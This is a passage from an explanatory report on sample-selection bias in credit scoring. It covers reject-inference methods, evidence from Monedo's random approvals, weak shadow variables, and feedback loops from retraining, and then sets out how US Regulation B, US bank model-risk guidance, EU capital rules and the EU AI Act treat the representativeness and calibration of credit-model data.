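Heckman's two-equation model, from 1979, tries to estimate the difference instead of assuming it. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, describe the problem it addresses as one of a missing variable that links approval to later repayment. In the version for yes-or-no outcomes, the equations are:

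the bank approves if g(X, Q) + u > 0

the borrower repays if h(X) + e > 0

Here u and e stand for everything the analyst cannot see. If they are unrelated, selection is on predictors and the analyst can fit the second equation alone. If they are positively related, the bank approves people who are safer than their records suggest. Q affects approval but not repayment, and having such a variable makes the estimate much more believable.

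Suppose a bank has two branches with similar applicants. One branch has a small lending budget and approves 40% of applicants with a given record, while the other approves 80%. The approved applicants repay at 92% in the strict branch and 90% in the lenient one. If the lenient branch would have approved everyone whom the strict branch approved, its additional borrowers must repay at 88%. If repayment keeps falling in a straight line as the bank approves more applicants, the remaining 20% would repay at 85%, and all applicants with this record at 89%.

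The branches' data cover the first 80% of applicants, but the figure for the last 20% is an extrapolation. Heckman's model uses a bell curve for u and e instead of the straight line. If u and e don't follow a bell curve, or the budget affected repayment in some other way, the answer will be wrong.

### A test on randomly approved loans

Researchers can rarely check these methods, because they don't know whether refused applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues could check them because Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain without using its model. Monedo had also chosen 39,579 people in the usual way and refused 18,047 applicants. Only 34% of the people approved without the model repaid, compared with 61% of those chosen in the usual way. Part of this 27-point gap reflects differences in people's records that a model can take into account.

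The study used the AUC, which measures only ranking, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier score = average of (f − Y)²

A person with a score of 0.90 adds 0.01 to the Brier total if they repay and 0.81 if they default, so a lower Brier score is better. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the model separates people who repay from those who default, so it is the more relevant measure here, though not a pure test of calibration. A model that gave everyone in the random sample a score of 0.34 would be calibrated but useless for ranking, with a Brier score of 0.224.

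Kozodoi and colleagues first asked whether a lender could predict how its model would perform on all applicants. They estimated both measures in several ways and compared the estimates with the model's actual performance on the random loans. The table shows the typical error of each estimate.

| Data used to check the model | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted customers | 0.1234 | 0.0306 |
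| Accepted customers, reweighted | 0.1277 | 0.0348 |
| Accepted and refused applicants, Bayesian method | 0.0111 | 0.0073 |

An error of 0.1234 is large for a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. In an earlier study, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) trained a set of models and ranked them by AUC, first on accepted customers and then on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.0132, so choosing a model by its AUC on accepted customers would have been little better than choosing at random.

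The Bayesian method starts from an existing score for each refused applicant. If the score implies a 40% chance of repaying, a computer marks the person as repaid with a probability of 40%. It does this for everyone the lender refused, then calculates the AUC or Brier score on accepted and refused applicants together. It repeats the process many times and averages the results. The method worked well at Monedo, but it can't test a score's calibration among refused applicants if that same score generated their outcomes, because the score will look perfectly calibrated however wrong it is.

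The second experiment tested corrections to the model itself. All the models in the table made predictions for the randomly approved borrowers.

| How the model was trained | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted customers only | 0.7984 | 0.1819 |
| All refused applicants counted as defaulters | 0.6676 | 0.2347 |
| Two-equation model, standard version | 0.7444 | 0.2124 |
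| Two-equation model, best version | 0.8034 | 0.1828 |
| Outcomes inferred from bureau scores | 0.7978 | 0.1860 |
| Reweighting | 0.8040 | 0.1840 |
| Parcelling | 0.8038 | 0.1804 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.8166 | 0.1761 |

Most corrections made little difference, and some did harm. Counting every refused applicant as a defaulter produced a worse Brier score than predicting a probability of 0.34 for everyone. Reweighting slightly improved the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks applicants, so a lender that looked only at the AUC would have adopted it. But it worsened the Brier score, which Kozodoi and colleagues read as a sign of poor calibration.

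The paper's own method, bias-aware self-learning, gave the best results. It discards refused applicants who look very different from customers, since guesses about them are unreliable, and those who look almost the same, since they add little information. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants for whom its predictions are most certain, and a more powerful model is trained on the enlarged data. The process repeats until the Bayesian check shows no further gain. The resulting model correctly ranked 817 of every 1,000 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter, compared with 798 for a model trained on customers alone. Its advantage over parcelling in the Brier score was not statistically significant.

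Simulations showed why the gains were small. When Kozodoi and colleagues labelled every refused applicant, the training data closely resembled the population, but wrong labels often cancelled out the benefit. Labelling about 3% of refused applicants gave the best Brier score. In another simulation, staff overrode some of the model's decisions based on a trait missing from its data. Heckman's model beat bias-aware self-learning only when staff overrode more than a fifth of the decisions, and did very badly when they overrode few. Heckman's model may therefore suit a bank where loan officers have a lot of discretion, but not an automated lender like Monedo.

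Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated that better checking would gain the lender more money than better training. For a $375 loan on which the lender loses half the amount due if the borrower defaults, the estimated gain was $2.97 per loan from training with bias-aware self-learning and $29.27 from using the Bayesian method to decide how many applicants to accept.

This is the best direct evidence on corrections, but it comes from one lender of very small loans with an unusually high default rate. The study also did not compare protected groups.

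### When the data cannot identify the correction

The earlier example of missing files showed that a bank cannot tell from its records alone whether a repayment rate of 94.7% is genuine. It can sometimes find out by using a shadow variable, a trait that predicts repayment but has no effect on approval once repayment and the other predictors are known. By contrast, Q in Heckman's model affects approval but not repayment.

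Take 2,000 applicants with the same record, 1,000 of whom have the trait. Among those with it, the bank approves 380 people who repay and 10 who default. Among those without it, the figures are 340 and 30. Let a be the share of repayers whom the bank approves and b the share of defaulters. Since each set has 1,000 people:

380/a + 10/b = 1,000

340/a + 30/b = 1,000

The only solution is a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, so the bank approves repayers twice as often as defaulters. Of the 2,000 applicants, 90% would have repaid, compared with 94.7% of those approved. But if the trait were unrelated to repayment, both sets would contain 360 approved repayers and 20 approved defaulters. The two equations would then be identical and have infinitely many solutions.

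*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) found almost exactly this problem in a study Bücker co-wrote in 2013. A German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The original study used the time an applicant had lived at their current address as the shadow variable, because it was the trait least related to acceptance. Bücker reproduced the published results and then tested whether this trait predicted repayment. It scored 0.33 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 10.

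The 2013 study estimated that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times as high for a person who would repay as for an otherwise similar person who would default. Bücker's new 95% range runs from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times, and Bücker does not claim to have shown that even this range is reliable. At the published estimate, the effective sample size was 154. The data are not enough to determine how strongly the bank selected people by unseen traits, and therefore how large a correction the scores need.

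None of the bank's other 12 traits would have done better. Those that plausibly had no effect on acceptance barely predicted repayment, and the best predictor of repayment, the credit bureau score, clearly affected acceptance. Bücker found the same pattern in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014. Lenders build their models to predict repayment, so a trait that helps predict it also affects who gets a loan. An exception would be a trait that is related to repayment in a way the lender's model cannot represent. For example, if people with middling values repaid best and the bank's model could fit only a straight line, the bank might miss the trait.

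This argument is convincing about shadow variables, but it does not show that every lender needs one. In Bücker's proof, approval depends only on recorded traits and chance. That is selection on predictors, so a flexible model fitted to customer data would need no correction. A lender needs a shadow variable when staff also act on information that the analyst lacks.

Even if the German bank had accepted applicants based only on the predictors, it would have had little usable data for correcting the error. It accepted 63.4% of existing customers who applied but only 6.5% of new ones. A reweighting method would have to count one accepted applicant 307 times, and the effective sample size would be 342. Restricting the analysis to existing customers makes the weights less extreme, but it excludes new customers, about whom the bank knows least.

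A bank in this position can still put limits on the error. If people who would repay are at most 1.65 times as likely to get a loan as otherwise identical people who would default, then by the earlier odds formula, a recorded repayment rate of 90% means a true rate of at least 84.5%. Bücker made a similar calculation for nine traits that had seemed to predict repayment among the bank's existing customers. With the same limit of 1.65, it was still clear at 95% confidence whether the trait raised or lowered the chance of repayment for only one of the nine, the lowest class of bureau score.

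### Retraining on the model's own decisions

Lenders retrain their models as new repayments come in, but this corrects errors in only one direction. Suppose a bank lends only to people with scores of at least 0.85. If it gives a score of 0.90 to people who repay 80% of the time, it lends to them, sees the defaults and lowers the score. If it gives 0.80 to people who would repay 90% of the time, it refuses them and never learns that the score was too low. This second error can last indefinitely, and it is likely to affect people who were already rare in the customer base.

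Scarone and Baeza-Yates simulated this cycle in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025). Their simulated bank trains a model on a random sample of borrowers, lends to new applicants predicted to repay, and then retrains the model on the enlarged data. Because they used real datasets in which every outcome was known, they could compare the bank's model with one trained on everyone. Precision and recall, two common measures of correct classification, improved over time, but accuracy fell slightly and the data became more biased.

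Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, added reject inference to the cycle and found a different pattern, in which accuracy rose while recall collapsed and the models became worse at screening out defaulters. If 85% of applicants repay, a lender can be right 85% of the time by approving everyone, without identifying any defaulters. The two papers differ on which measure improves, but in both a lender could see a standard measure improve while its model got worse.

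The 2026 paper recommends that the lender approve some applicants it would normally refuse. Approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. The result held for two kinds of model and three datasets.

### What random approvals cost

Random approvals are the best way to learn about refused applicants, because they require no theory of why the bank refused those people. But the claim that they cost almost nothing may not hold for a real lender, because the three datasets contain only people who had already received credit, and 77% to 87% of them repaid. The people "refused" in the simulation were therefore much more likely to repay than many real refused applicants.

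At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 people approved without scoring fell at least three months behind. If they had repaid like the lender's usual customers, about 770 would have fallen that far behind. Kozodoi and colleagues based their profit estimates on American figures for small loans, which averaged $375 at 17.33% interest. On those terms, if the lender recovered half the amount due after a default, it would lose an average of about $80 per random approval, or about $158,000 for the whole sample. The losses would be much greater for larger loans.

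Defaulting also harms borrowers, whose damaged credit records may make the next loan harder to get. But about 670 people in the sample repaid, and some of them would presumably have been refused a loan under Monedo's model. If the experiment leads to better scores, later applicants like them also benefit. Borrowers who default get no such benefit, which is a reason to keep the loans small and the repayment terms lenient. The drawback is that people may repay a small, lenient loan more reliably than the loan the bank actually wants to offer.

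A small experiment may also reveal little about protected groups. If Monedo had approved 5% of the people it refused, it would have made about 900 additional loans. If a third of those loans were repaid, the standard error of the repayment rate would be 1.6 percentage points. For a group that made up a tenth of those borrowers, it would be 5 percentage points, which is too large for the lender to detect most of the calibration errors described so far.

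A lender can reduce the cost by varying the chance of approval. It might approve 20% of applicants just below the cut-off and 2% of those far below it, then count each approved applicant in the first group five times and each in the second 50 times. It has to record these chances, and it has to give every applicant some chance of approval because it learns nothing about the people it leaves out. The large weights again reduce the effective sample size.

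Random approvals reach only people who apply. A bank could send offers to randomly chosen people who have never been its customers, but very few may respond, as the South African lender found.

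## What do the rules require of the data behind a credit model?

Lenders that make random loans to test their scores do so voluntarily. The main American rules focus on whether a credit model works for the lender's own applicants, and the EU's capital rules on whether it works for a bank's own borrowers. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires data that represent the people the model will score, but this requirement won't apply to credit models until December 2027. None of these rules explicitly requires calibration within protected groups.

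| Rule | Whom the data must represent | Calibration for each group? | Would it catch a model that is right for current customers and wrong for new ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B, scoring systems | Recent applicants for credit | Not required | Only after new loans go bad, and only if the model uses age |
| US model-risk guidance (2026) | Not specified | Not mentioned | Perhaps, but banks need not follow it |
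| EU capital rules | The bank's actual borrowers | Not required | Only after the new customers have borrowed |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The people the model is meant to score | Not required, but developers must document accuracy for specific groups | Often, unless the difference lies in unseen traits |

### The American test for a scoring system

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and broadened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have used certain consumer rights. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the version that covers most lenders, and the Federal Reserve maintains a parallel version for some car dealers.

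Both versions define an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* sets out four conditions:

- The data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period.
- The system's purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
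- Its developers must use accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it when necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

The data must therefore cover applicants, who are a wider group than the bank's customers but still exclude people who never applied. The definition does not specify how a lender should classify applicants it refused. A lender could perhaps meet the definition by counting them all as uncreditworthy, although this was the worst correction in the Monedo experiment.

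A lender may use a system obtained from someone else. If it cannot validate the system on its own credit experience during development, it must validate it once it has enough experience. A system that fails no longer qualifies for that lender. Suppose a bank buys a model that gives a score of 0.93 to a group of people in its market, 90% of whom repay. The bank should eventually see the error in its new loans. It would not see scores that are too low, because it would refuse those applicants.

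The commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) suggests checking the delinquency rate in each score interval, which is close to drawing a reliability curve. It also suggests comparing recent applicants with those used to validate the system. It does not suggest doing either check separately for each protected group.

A system has to meet this definition only if the lender wants to use age as a predictor. Even then, the regulation can require a miscalibrated model, because a lender may not treat being 62 or older less favourably than being in any younger age group. If 45-year-olds with a certain record repay at 95% and 70-year-olds with the same record repay at 92%, a lender that scores the younger group correctly has to overestimate the older group's repayment rate by at least three percentage points.

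### Limits on using and collecting protected class

Under the CFPB commentary, age is the only one of these protected traits that a scoring system may use as a variable. This is why group-blind models are the norm in the United States. The restriction also prevents a lender from recalibrating its scores separately for each race or adding race and sex to its model, even though adding them corrected the miscalibration in the audit by Coots and colleagues.

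A lender usually cannot ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. For home loans, however, it must request some of this information so that regulators can monitor compliance. A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance, but it must then tell the applicant that answering is optional, why it is asking, and that the law forbids it to discriminate on the basis of the answer.

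A mortgage lender can therefore check calibration within groups using the race and sex its borrowers reported. A lender that makes personal loans usually has only estimates of these, which can hide part of the miscalibration. During the 2026 rulemaking, some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still use such estimates to check their compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also narrowed a 2023 rule on collecting data about small-business loans, according to KPMG (2026), so researchers will also have less data on those loans.

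### Errors that nobody intended

A bank can miscalibrate its scores for a protected group without meaning to. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, or the "effects test", which could make a neutral practice illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful means could reasonably meet that need as well.

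This test would have caught only some calibration errors. If a bank's scores were too low for a group that was rare among its customers, and a more accurate lawful model was available, refused applicants might have had a legal claim. But correcting the group-blind model in the audit by Coots and colleagues would have lowered Black applicants' approval rate, so this test, which looked for harmful effects on access to credit, would not have required the correction.

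The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule published in April 2026. Using a neutral predictor now violates the regulation only if the lender uses it as a stand-in for a protected trait, intending to help or harm people because of that trait. An accidental error caused by the make-up of the customer base doesn't meet that condition.

The legal dispute is about whether the wording of the 1974 Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect", on which the Supreme Court relied when it recognised disparate impact under other laws. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report in which lawmakers expected courts to consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also note that the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact under a section of the Fair Housing Act that contains no such phrase. The CFPB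 replies that the same section includes an exemption for property appraisers that makes sense only if disparate impact applies, and that the 1974 Act has no similar exemption. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for the 1974 Act.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other organisations have sued to overturn the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21, 2026. The schedule for written arguments runs until January 12, 2027. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws also allow such claims. The CFPB's rule did not change the Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B for car dealers, which has a footnote supporting the effects test.

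### Who feels welcome to apply

The Act's ban on discrimination protects applicants, so a lender could get around it by discouraging people from applying. Regulation B separately prohibits this, and that rule affects who enters a bank's data. The earlier version of the rule prohibited statements that would discourage, on a prohibited basis, a reasonable person from applying, and its commentary also referred to acts and practices.

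The CFPB narrowed this rule in 2026. It now covers only words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants. The lender must also know, or have reason to know, that the message would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. A sign offering credit only to people under 65 would still be illegal. But an advertisement that encourages one group to apply does not count as discouraging people outside its intended audience. A bank could therefore aim all its advertising at one group without breaking this particular rule, and its customer base would then represent everyone else less well.

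The same rulemaking restricted one way of filling such gaps. Lenders could previously set up special credit programmes for people who shared a protected trait and would otherwise have been unlikely to get credit, or would have got it on worse terms. These loans would also have provided repayment data on people missing from the customer base. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for such programmes. They can still look for new borrowers in other ways, such as approving some applicants at random.

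### Guidance for American banks

Bank regulators used to give more specific advice about using a model on new people. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, warned that a scorecard built on one bank's data might predict poorly in other markets. A bank that used its scorecard in a new market was supposed to compare the populations before or soon after doing so. It then had to show that the model was valid there as soon as it had a large enough sample of applicants. A bank that bought a model had to show that the people whose data was used to develop it resembled the bank's current customers.

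The OCC had also seen some banks lose far more than expected on mailed credit offers, although borrowers in each score range repaid almost as predicted. Losses were higher because people with weaker scores accepted the offers more often than the banks expected, and people with stronger scores accepted them less often.

Even this guidance did not require calibration. In one of its examples, a model's development data had 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, but the bank's later accounts at that score had only 30, so the share of bad accounts roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%. The OCC still considered the model a valid predictor because it ranked borrowers correctly. A bank that set interest rates from the original figures would have charged too little.

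The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 guidance in April 2026, when the three federal banking agencies also replaced their 2011 general guidance on models. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes good practice in broader terms. It says banks should monitor whether a model still works when their clients or markets change, and consider further analysis before using it beyond its original purpose. They should also compare predictions with outcomes and understand the data behind any model they buy.

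A bank that followed this advice carefully would have a fair chance of noticing that its model was wrong for new customers. But the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance does not mention protected groups, so a bank could follow all of it without checking its model's calibration for each one.

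### European capital rules

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation allows some banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to cover losses. Article 174 requires the data used to build such a model to represent the bank's actual borrowers or exposures. Article 179 also requires the lending standards in force when the data was generated to be comparable with the bank's current ones. If several banks pool their data, the pool must represent the portfolio of the bank that uses it.

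These rules come close to requiring calibration. Article 185 requires banks to compare the actual default rate in each risk grade with the estimated rate, and to investigate if the difference is larger than expected. However, Article 179 requires banks to add a safety margin for estimation errors, so their default estimates are deliberately a little high. The Article 185 comparison is by risk grade, not by protected group.

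A bank's existing customers are the population that matters for calculating capital, but they are the wrong population for judging newcomers. In the earlier example about savings, the bank's customers repaid at 93%, compared with 90% for the wider population. The bank should use 93% to estimate losses on loans it has already made and 90% to decide whether to lend to a randomly chosen outsider. It may be tempted to use one number for both, because the regulation also expects the ratings behind its capital calculations to play an essential role in approving loans. If the bank expands and its new borrowers repay at 90%, the check by risk grade should eventually show the problem, but only after the bank has made the loans.

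### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act bases its data requirements on a model's purpose instead of a bank's existing loans. Annex III classifies AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for Annex III systems apply from December 2, 2027. An EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2, 2026.

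The duty falls on the provider, the firm that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. A bank that builds a model for its own use is therefore a provider. If it sells the model to lenders elsewhere, the data need to represent those lenders' applicants as well as its own customers. This requirement is tied much more closely to the target population than anything in the American rules or the EU's capital rules.

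Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent them. The technical documentation must describe how accurate the system is for specific groups. But a provider could report a similar AUC for men and women even if the system's scores were five points too high for one group and five points too low for the other.

European lenders may find it easier than American ones to check a model's calibration by group. EU privacy law gives special protection to data on race, ethnic origin, religion and health, but not to data on sex. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only when other data would not be enough. The Digital Omnibus extended the legal basis for some of this work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This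 permission allows lenders to check calibration by race but does not give them a general right to use race as a predictor.

Whether a model that is wrong for new applicants would breach the Act depends on how regulators interpret "sufficiently representative". Suppose a bank builds a model on customers in one wealthy city and plans to use it across the country. Differences in income and debts would be easy to see, and the bank would have to deal with them. But if its customers differed from the new applicants only in an unseen trait such as savings, the data could look representative even though the scores were too high. Article 10 also requires providers to identify gaps in their data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them, so a regulator could ask the bank what it had done about the people whose repayment it had never seen.
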